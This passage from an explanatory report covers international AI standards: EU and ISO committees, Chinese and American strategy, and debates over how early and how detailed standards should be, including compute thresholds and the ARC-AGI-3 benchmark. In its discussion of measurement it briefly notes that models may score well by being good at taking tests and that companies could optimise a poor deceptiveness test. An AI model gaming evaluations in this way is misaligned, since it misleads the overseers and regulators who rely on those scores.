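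Outsiders have found the process hard to follow. Until the first drafts went out for public comment, people needed insider access to get a clear picture, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service. The European consumer body ANEC says its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, questioned the range of experts on JTC 21 and the rules on transparency. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for improvements, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

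### Purchasing, certificates and trade

Outside EU product law, AI standards gain force less directly, as when a public buyer writes one into a tender. EU purchasing law requires the buyer to accept an equivalent, while American policy directs federal agencies to prefer voluntary standards to their own rules where practical. The failed mandate for OSI shows that a government purchasing requirement does not guarantee that a standard will be adopted, but a management standard is easier to require than a network protocol because a supplier can adopt it without waiting for anyone else.

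Laws can also refer to standards without requiring them. A Texas law of 2025 offers a defence to companies that find and deal with a violation while following the "most recent version" of a federal guide to AI risk, or another recognised framework. This wording lets an update take effect without new legislation, whereas the EU has to cite each new edition. It also means that legislators accept future versions without having seen them.

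Private customers may ask for a certificate. By January 2025 Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic both held certificates to ISO/IEC 42001. In 2025 ISO and the IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

Trade law could matter most in the long run. Under the WTO agreement at issue in the sardine dispute, a country whose exporters followed ISO/IEC 42001 might argue that the EU should have based its rules on that standard. The EU could reply that the standard doesn't suit the Act's aim of protecting people from harm. The agreement covers goods, so it would apply more clearly to AI in a medical scanner than to a chatbot sold as an online service. No WTO panel has ruled on an AI standard yet.

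### China, the United States and the summits

China has made AI standards a national project. At a press conference on 24 November 2026, an official of its market regulator said that China leads 29 general international AI standards and 49 for particular industries, as 付 (2026) reported in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*. These 78 include both published standards and projects that have barely started. Even if all 29 general projects belonged to SC 42, they would make up less than a third of its 92 published and planned standards, and some probably belong to other committees. The industry projects are spread over 15 technical bodies and cover subjects such as water supply and warehouses.

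China's influence on drafting has clearly grown, though. In November 2024 a Chinese expert led one of SC 42's five main working groups. Two years later Chinese experts led two of them, according to *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026), an article in the overseas edition of the People's Daily. China also has 155 expert registrations in the committee. It still has one vote in formal ballots, like every other member country, so these experts matter mainly while a group is choosing the wording.

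Chinese officials cite one of their standards, ISO/IEC 5259-4 on managing data quality, as proof of success abroad. They say European institutions have adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. That may be loosely true, but in October 2026 EN 18286 was the only standard that gave a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, and JTC 21 is writing its own standard on datasets.

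China is also promoting its national standards directly. It is translating 78 of them (unrelated to the other 78) into 12 languages and has started joint AI standards projects with Laos and Cambodia. One series covers how AI agents connect to each other, as A2A does. If Chinese suppliers built their agents to that series and American ones used A2A, the two groups would need converters, as telephone networks using different coding laws did. A split is not certain, because Chinese companies such as Alibaba have also supported MCP.

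The American government has been suspicious of international work on AI rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. That month China proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) concludes that the two countries had moved further apart a year later. Engineers from both countries still sit on SC 42, which has had an American chair since it began.

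The summits have not made technical choices. The ITU, ISO and the IEC held an AI standards summit in Seoul in December 2025 and ended it with a joint statement promising more attention to human rights and wider participation. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where its scientific panel released a preliminary report on risks and opportunities. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the initiatives that the Secretary-General announced there, including a pledge on child safety and a plan for openness about AI's environmental effects. A common way to measure energy use would make that plan more useful, and JTC 21 is drafting a standard on evaluating environmental impact.

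Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. The EU is also interested in a global deal, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Such a compact would probably state principles and leave the detail to others. For example, governments that agreed to share AI incident reports would need to record the same facts about each incident, and SC 42 is already drafting a list of what those reports should contain.

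## Arguments about how early and how detailed AI standards should be

People who work on AI standards disagree about whether standards committees are developing them too slowly or too fast. Few AI standards have been in use long enough to show how they age, so the evidence comes mainly from interviews with the people involved and from comparisons with other technologies.

### Fifty interviews about fairness

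For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. They chose people with different interests, including members of formal standards bodies, staff of rival organisations such as business consortia, and officials and companies that use standards. They wanted outsiders because, as one interviewee put it, "to some standards-makers, everything looks like a nail". They asked about existing standards, whether these suit the most advanced systems, and who should fill the gaps.

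The study focused on how to make large language models (the systems behind chatbots) treat people fairly. Interviewees generally thought the formal standards bodies had good reputations and sound procedures and could help. But few companies had adopted international AI standards, partly because business groups and government institutes publish competing guidance and companies feel overwhelmed by the choice. Taking part in standards work is also expensive. One interviewee said that big technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Some AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent.

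Fairness is hard to standardise because countries define it differently. An American rule of thumb treats hiring as suspect if one group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. If an employer accepts 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's rate is 84 percent of the men's, so the employer passes. One interviewee said that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain.

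Interviewees also thought the formal standards bodies were too slow. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months, and efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. Meanwhile the technology had changed, and most established methods for reducing bias suit programs that sort people into categories, where an auditor can count, for example, who got an interview. A language model writes text, and there is much less agreement on what makes a text fair.

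Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies such as ISO should keep to established, "trailing-edge" matters such as management procedures, while consortia and government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, should write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications. They argue that dimensions and performance requirements are enough to build and test a shipping container, but that an AI standard needs a further layer of detail, which changes too fast for ISO to keep up with.

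A sample chosen for variety is useful for identifying problems but not for measuring how common each opinion is. Fairness is also an unusually difficult case, because a committee writing a form for reporting AI incidents, for example, doesn't have to settle what justice requires. The finding about speed is easier to generalise, since the same procedures apply whatever the subject.

### Lessons from four other sectors

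Faveri and colleagues worked for a Montreal AI centre, with money from Google's charitable arm. They compared nanotechnology, European environmental data, telecommunications and the internet by asking the same questions about each: why people needed common rules, what the political and commercial climate was, what they tried, and how it turned out. They drew four lessons for AI:

- Write rules that can adapt.
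- Agree on definitions and measurements early.
- Build in ways to check compliance instead of relying on trust.
- Have engineers and regulators work together.

The lesson about adapting comes mainly from INSPIRE, a 2007 European law on sharing maps and environmental data. Its specifications were written for data that rarely changed, so the Netherlands had to build costly extra software to connect live air-quality measurements. The lesson about checking comes from the telegraph. Its international rules relied on countries cooperating, but Britain cut Germany's undersea cables in the First World War.

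The nanotechnology case is the most useful for AI because it concerns measurement. In 2011 the European Commission defined a nanomaterial as one in which at least half the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Laboratories had no agreed way to count the particles, and different instruments classified the same material differently. If 55 of every 100 particles in a powder are small enough, an instrument that misses 11 of them will count 44 out of 89, or 49 percent, and the rules will not apply to the powder. A project with 29 partners then assessed more than 40 measuring techniques and wrote 23 detailed procedures.

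Faveri and colleagues see this as a reason to act early, because they think the methods would have cost less to develop when the technology was younger. But by their own account, the instruments were still changing fast and nobody knew how well they worked, so a committee probably could not have chosen good methods in 2011. The case shows more clearly that a definition is of little use until people can measure what it defines. It also shows that an early definition can prompt the necessary research. When the Commission revised its definition in 2022, the project's software could accommodate the change.

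Their best example of early action is the telegraph convention of 1865, which states signed before incompatible systems had spread too far. Its success also depended on the members correcting it within three years to allow a second kind of machine.

### The case for standardising soon

In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) was an early advocate of engaging in standards work "sooner rather than later". He expected it to become more contentious as governments and companies had more to defend. He also thought modest early agreements on definitions or measurement could lead to stronger ones, as a framework treaty on the ozone layer led to binding limits.

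Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) make a more specific proposal in *Position*. Every AI system would carry a file that other software can read, much as packaged food carries a nutrition label. The file would report at least one overall measure of fairness and one that compares groups of people, the energy the system uses, and where its training data came from. Each country could apply its own legal limits to the same facts. Their precedent is the machine-readable list of a program's components, which spread without a treaty because the American government required it from suppliers.

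The strongest argument for speed is that companies are already building on their own formats, so waiting does not keep the choice open.

One objection to setting detailed standards early is that a committee can't standardise a number that nobody knows how to measure. Wasi and colleagues say that systems "must" report the energy they use in operation, under standard test conditions, but NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) lists energy among the subjects that need more scientific work before they are standardised. A sensible compromise would be to specify where the energy figure goes in each system's file and require companies to state how they obtained it. Buyers could then read every file, though they could not yet rank the systems by energy use.

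Early agreement could also weaken later rules. Cihon hopes that first texts will grow into stronger rules, but Rabitz's theory predicts that later rules will copy weak first texts. Both could be right, so it is important to word even a modest first text carefully.

### The case for waiting

Many researchers think the science of testing AI is too immature for some standards, though hardly anyone argues for postponing all of them. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the field still has no general theory of measurement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that current methods of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. An AI system may score well because it is good at taking tests, the results may not hold outside the laboratory, or the test may not capture an abstract quality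 such as deceptiveness at all.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed published safety tests and found that only 38 percent explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, an external regulation or a social standard. The tests also measure safety only indirectly. A researcher turns "safety" into a set of questions and then turns the answers into a score, and either step can introduce errors.

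NIST warned that a standard that gets ahead of the science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". The Commission's definition of nanomaterials at least described something physical that better instruments could count. If a committee standardized a poor test of AI deceptiveness, companies might spend years improving a score that had little to do with deception.

However, the lack of common standards also holds back the science. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that two laboratories may appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers. One might test whether a model helps a novice, and the other whether it helps a trained chemist. If neither states its assumption, readers won't notice that the results can't be compared. Researchers could agree now on what a test report must disclose,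 before they know which test is best.

### The case for stages

NIST proposed working on standards for different AI topics at different speeds. It sorted the topics into three groups by how much people need a standard, how urgently they need it, how much international work would help, and how much relevant science exists.

| NIST's judgement in July 2024 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Urgent and ready | Vocabulary, some test methods, records of where content came from, risk management, plans for responding to incidents |
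| Needed, but requires more scientific work | Energy use, datasets for testing |
| Needed, but requires much basic research | Explaining why a system gave an answer |

Even the subjects in the "ready" group have parts that are not ready. For example, NIST thought that red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, might need more research before it could be standardised. It regarded management procedures as especially important where good measures are missing, which helps explain why standards for these procedures dominate the list of AI standards in committee. Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, supported giving priority to subjects with science behind them.

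In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes a standard list of the smaller skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. AI companies would first agree on a draft through their industry forum, and bodies such as ISO would then complete it with academics and governments.

A considerable advantage of stages is that a committee can settle vocabulary before it knows how to test for deception. But someone has to judge when each subject is ready. NIST said that it had applied its criteria only qualitatively and that the groups might need reassessment. Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) reissued the plan the following April with only minor editorial changes.

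Another risk is that the first stage will determine the later ones, as could happen if companies submitted a finished agent protocol to ISO. Pistillo's plan would be safer if governments and outside researchers joined before companies adopted the list.

### Can software standards simply be updated?

The historical cases may seem a poor guide to AI because software is much easier to change than a runway or a ship. A company can send a new version to millions of users within days.

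But an AI standard also gains an installed base outside the software. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) recommends that governments refer to standards in regulations and purchasing, and says that standards can make commercial contracts easier. These uses help spread a standard, but they also make it harder to change. Suppose engineers could adapt a product to a new edition in a week, but 2,000 customers had contracts naming the old one. If each contract took ten hours to amend, the change would require 20,000 hours of work by people who don't work on the software. Auditors would also need retraining, and a law that cited the old edition might take years to amend.

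How well the historical cases apply depends on the sort of AI standard.

| AI standard | Closest historical case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols for agents, formats for content records | Website certificates | Few so far: both are software formats that many parties must read |
| Management standards | ISO 9001 | The product may change between two audits |
| Vocabulary | Codex's names for sardines | A definition of AI can decide whether a whole law applies |
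| Computing thresholds | Codex's limits on residues in food | The same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year |
| Tests of what a model can do | None | The thing under test changes within months, and developers can train for the test |

Among AI standards, agent protocols are the most like rail gauges. Roberts and Ziosi wrote that AI is "not like a rail gauge", because different companies' systems have little need to work together. That was a fair description of chatbots, but it is less true now that agents use one another's tools.

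AI management standards will probably develop as ISO 9001 did, with many certificates, slow conversions and modest revisions. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees pointed out that a certificate for a particular language model might lose its value soon after issue, because the model keeps changing. They suggested that certifying the organisation might work better. That certificate would last longer, but it would provide less information about the model people use.

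Historical standards are the least useful guide to AI standards that test capability. A limit on residue in meat can stay useful for decades because people's bodies keep reacting to the residue in much the same way. None of the historical standards had to measure something that improved as fast as AI does, or that could learn the answers to the test.

### One requirement, written three ways

A law that requires extra safety measures from the developers of the most capable AI models has to define which models those are, and the wording of that definition affects how long the rule will stay useful.

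| Version | Which models need the extra measures | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed computing threshold | Any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ operations | More efficient training |
| Named test | Any model that scores above 50 percent on ARC-AGI-3 | Rising scores |
| Current method | Any model that can learn unfamiliar tasks as well as most people, as shown by the best method available at release | Very little |

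The EU set the computing threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, explain that such thresholds are popular because computing power is a physical resource that officials can detect and count, and because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. A developer can also work out in advance whether a planned model will exceed the threshold.

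A fixed computing threshold exempts more capable models as training methods improve. If better methods halve the computing needed each year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched three years later with only 2.5 × 10²⁴, which would put the equally capable new model below the threshold. There is also no agreement on where to set the threshold. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶, while the international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. Experts also disagree about whether to count the computing that developers use to improve a model after its main training.

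A named test measures ability more directly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. It is a good example of how quickly a test can become outdated, although ARC Prize, the foundation that made it, did not design it for regulation. When ARC Prize announced the test on 25 March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent, a result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

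All these scores come from the standard setup, which treats every company's model alike. If a committee had started work on the day of the launch and finished in 18 months, ISO's shortest time, it would publish its standard in September 2027. The 50 percent line would have separated the leading models from the rest for only a few months, long before then.

The score also depends heavily on how the tester runs the model. OpenAI found that the standard setup discarded its model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

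Both have a point. The standard setup compares models under equal conditions, while the company's own shows what customers can get from the product. ARC Prize now publishes both results. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent at maximum effort and 38.6 percent at medium effort, so it could fall on either side of a legal threshold of 50 percent. With OpenAI's setup, it scored above 96 percent at every level of effort. A rule that named the test would therefore have to specify the setup and the effort as well. That detail is necessary for a fair comparison, but it gives the rule more ways to become outdated.

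The third version doesn't name a test, so it could stay in force while methods improve, but it makes different companies' results hard to compare. Suppose one company gives 100 volunteers an hour with its model to attempt a dangerous task, and 20 succeed. Another gives 100 volunteers a week, and 40 succeed. The regulator can't tell which model is more dangerous, because the second company's volunteers had far more time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites RAND Corporation research that found even small differences in testers' expertise and resources can change the results greatly.

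Scores are also harder to compare over time if a company changes its method each year, because a higher score may reflect a more capable model or an easier test. Companies could reduce this problem by running the old and new methods on the same models for a year, as laboratories do when they replace an instrument. They would also have to state who took part in the tests, how long participants had and which tools they used.

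Loose wording is another problem. Pistillo notes that observers could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons means in a company's safety policy. Even a good current test may not support a firm conclusion. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI safety institute as saying that such tests can't yet certify a system as safe.

The versions are more useful together. A computing threshold could select the models that need a closer look, a general duty could require developers to test them, and a separate list could name the tests and setups accepted for now. ICAO similarly divides its rules among texts that are harder or easier to change.

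### Ways to keep a standard changeable

A committee can revise, confirm or withdraw a standard at ISO's five-year reviews. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that the committee can also start a revision earlier. Five years may be reasonable for a vocabulary, but a test that aged as fast as ARC-AGI-3 would be of little use for more than four of those years.

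Some proposals for computing thresholds would have much more frequent reviews. Scholefield and colleagues cite one for governments to meet at least once a year and another for revising the threshold as often as every couple of months. Revising that often is feasible for a threshold that affects a handful of companies. It would be a bad idea for a management standard, because thousands of certificate holders might still be converting to one edition when the next appeared. A review date also only obliges a committee to look at the text, and members who like the old version can vote to confirm it.

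An expiry clause puts more pressure on committee members, because the standard lapses unless they renew it. Under ordinary rules, a committee that can't agree keeps the old standard, which benefits those who have built on it. With an expiry clause, a deadlock ends the standard, so its opponents gain by refusing to compromise. If a law depended on the standard, companies could suddenly have no approved way to comply. Letting the named test expire but keeping the general duty to test would be safer. The clause also needs an actual date, which ICAO's "temporary" permission to measure altitude in feet lacks.

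Extension points suit formats best. Wasi and colleagues propose files made up of separate parts with version numbers, so that a new measure can be added without changing the rest. They give the example of a field for a small model trained by copying a larger one. The field would link to the larger model's record so that buyers could trace the energy used to train it. The history of website certificates suggests that this can work for decades if programmers keep using the mechanism and someone removes obsolete parts. But if too many parts are optional, two companies can both follow the format and report nothing in common, much like the problem OSI's options caused. Requiring every company to report a small set of the same measures would prevent this.

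The most promising remedy for numbers and named tests is to put them in an annex that a smaller body can change. The Commission has a similar power to adjust the EU's computing threshold. Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour would apply the same idea to standards. Formal bodies would write the general requirements, and AI safety institutes or consortia would supply the tests. The business consortium MLCommons, which develops AI tests, already has a formal link to the ISO/IEC committee, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the committee's relations with the safety institutes appeared weak.

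If such annexes are only guidance, countries may apply them differently. INSPIRE's non-binding technical guides, for example, gave governments flexibility but produced inconsistent data. If the annexes are binding, whoever writes them has considerable power with less scrutiny. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates a small group of like-minded countries as quick and expert but low in legitimacy, and a worldwide committee as legitimate but slow. A small body could write the annex, and the full committee could keep the right to reject a change within, say, three months. ICAO's members have a similar right over the standards its Council adopts. A new test could then take effect within months, and countries outside the small group could still stop one they thought unfair.
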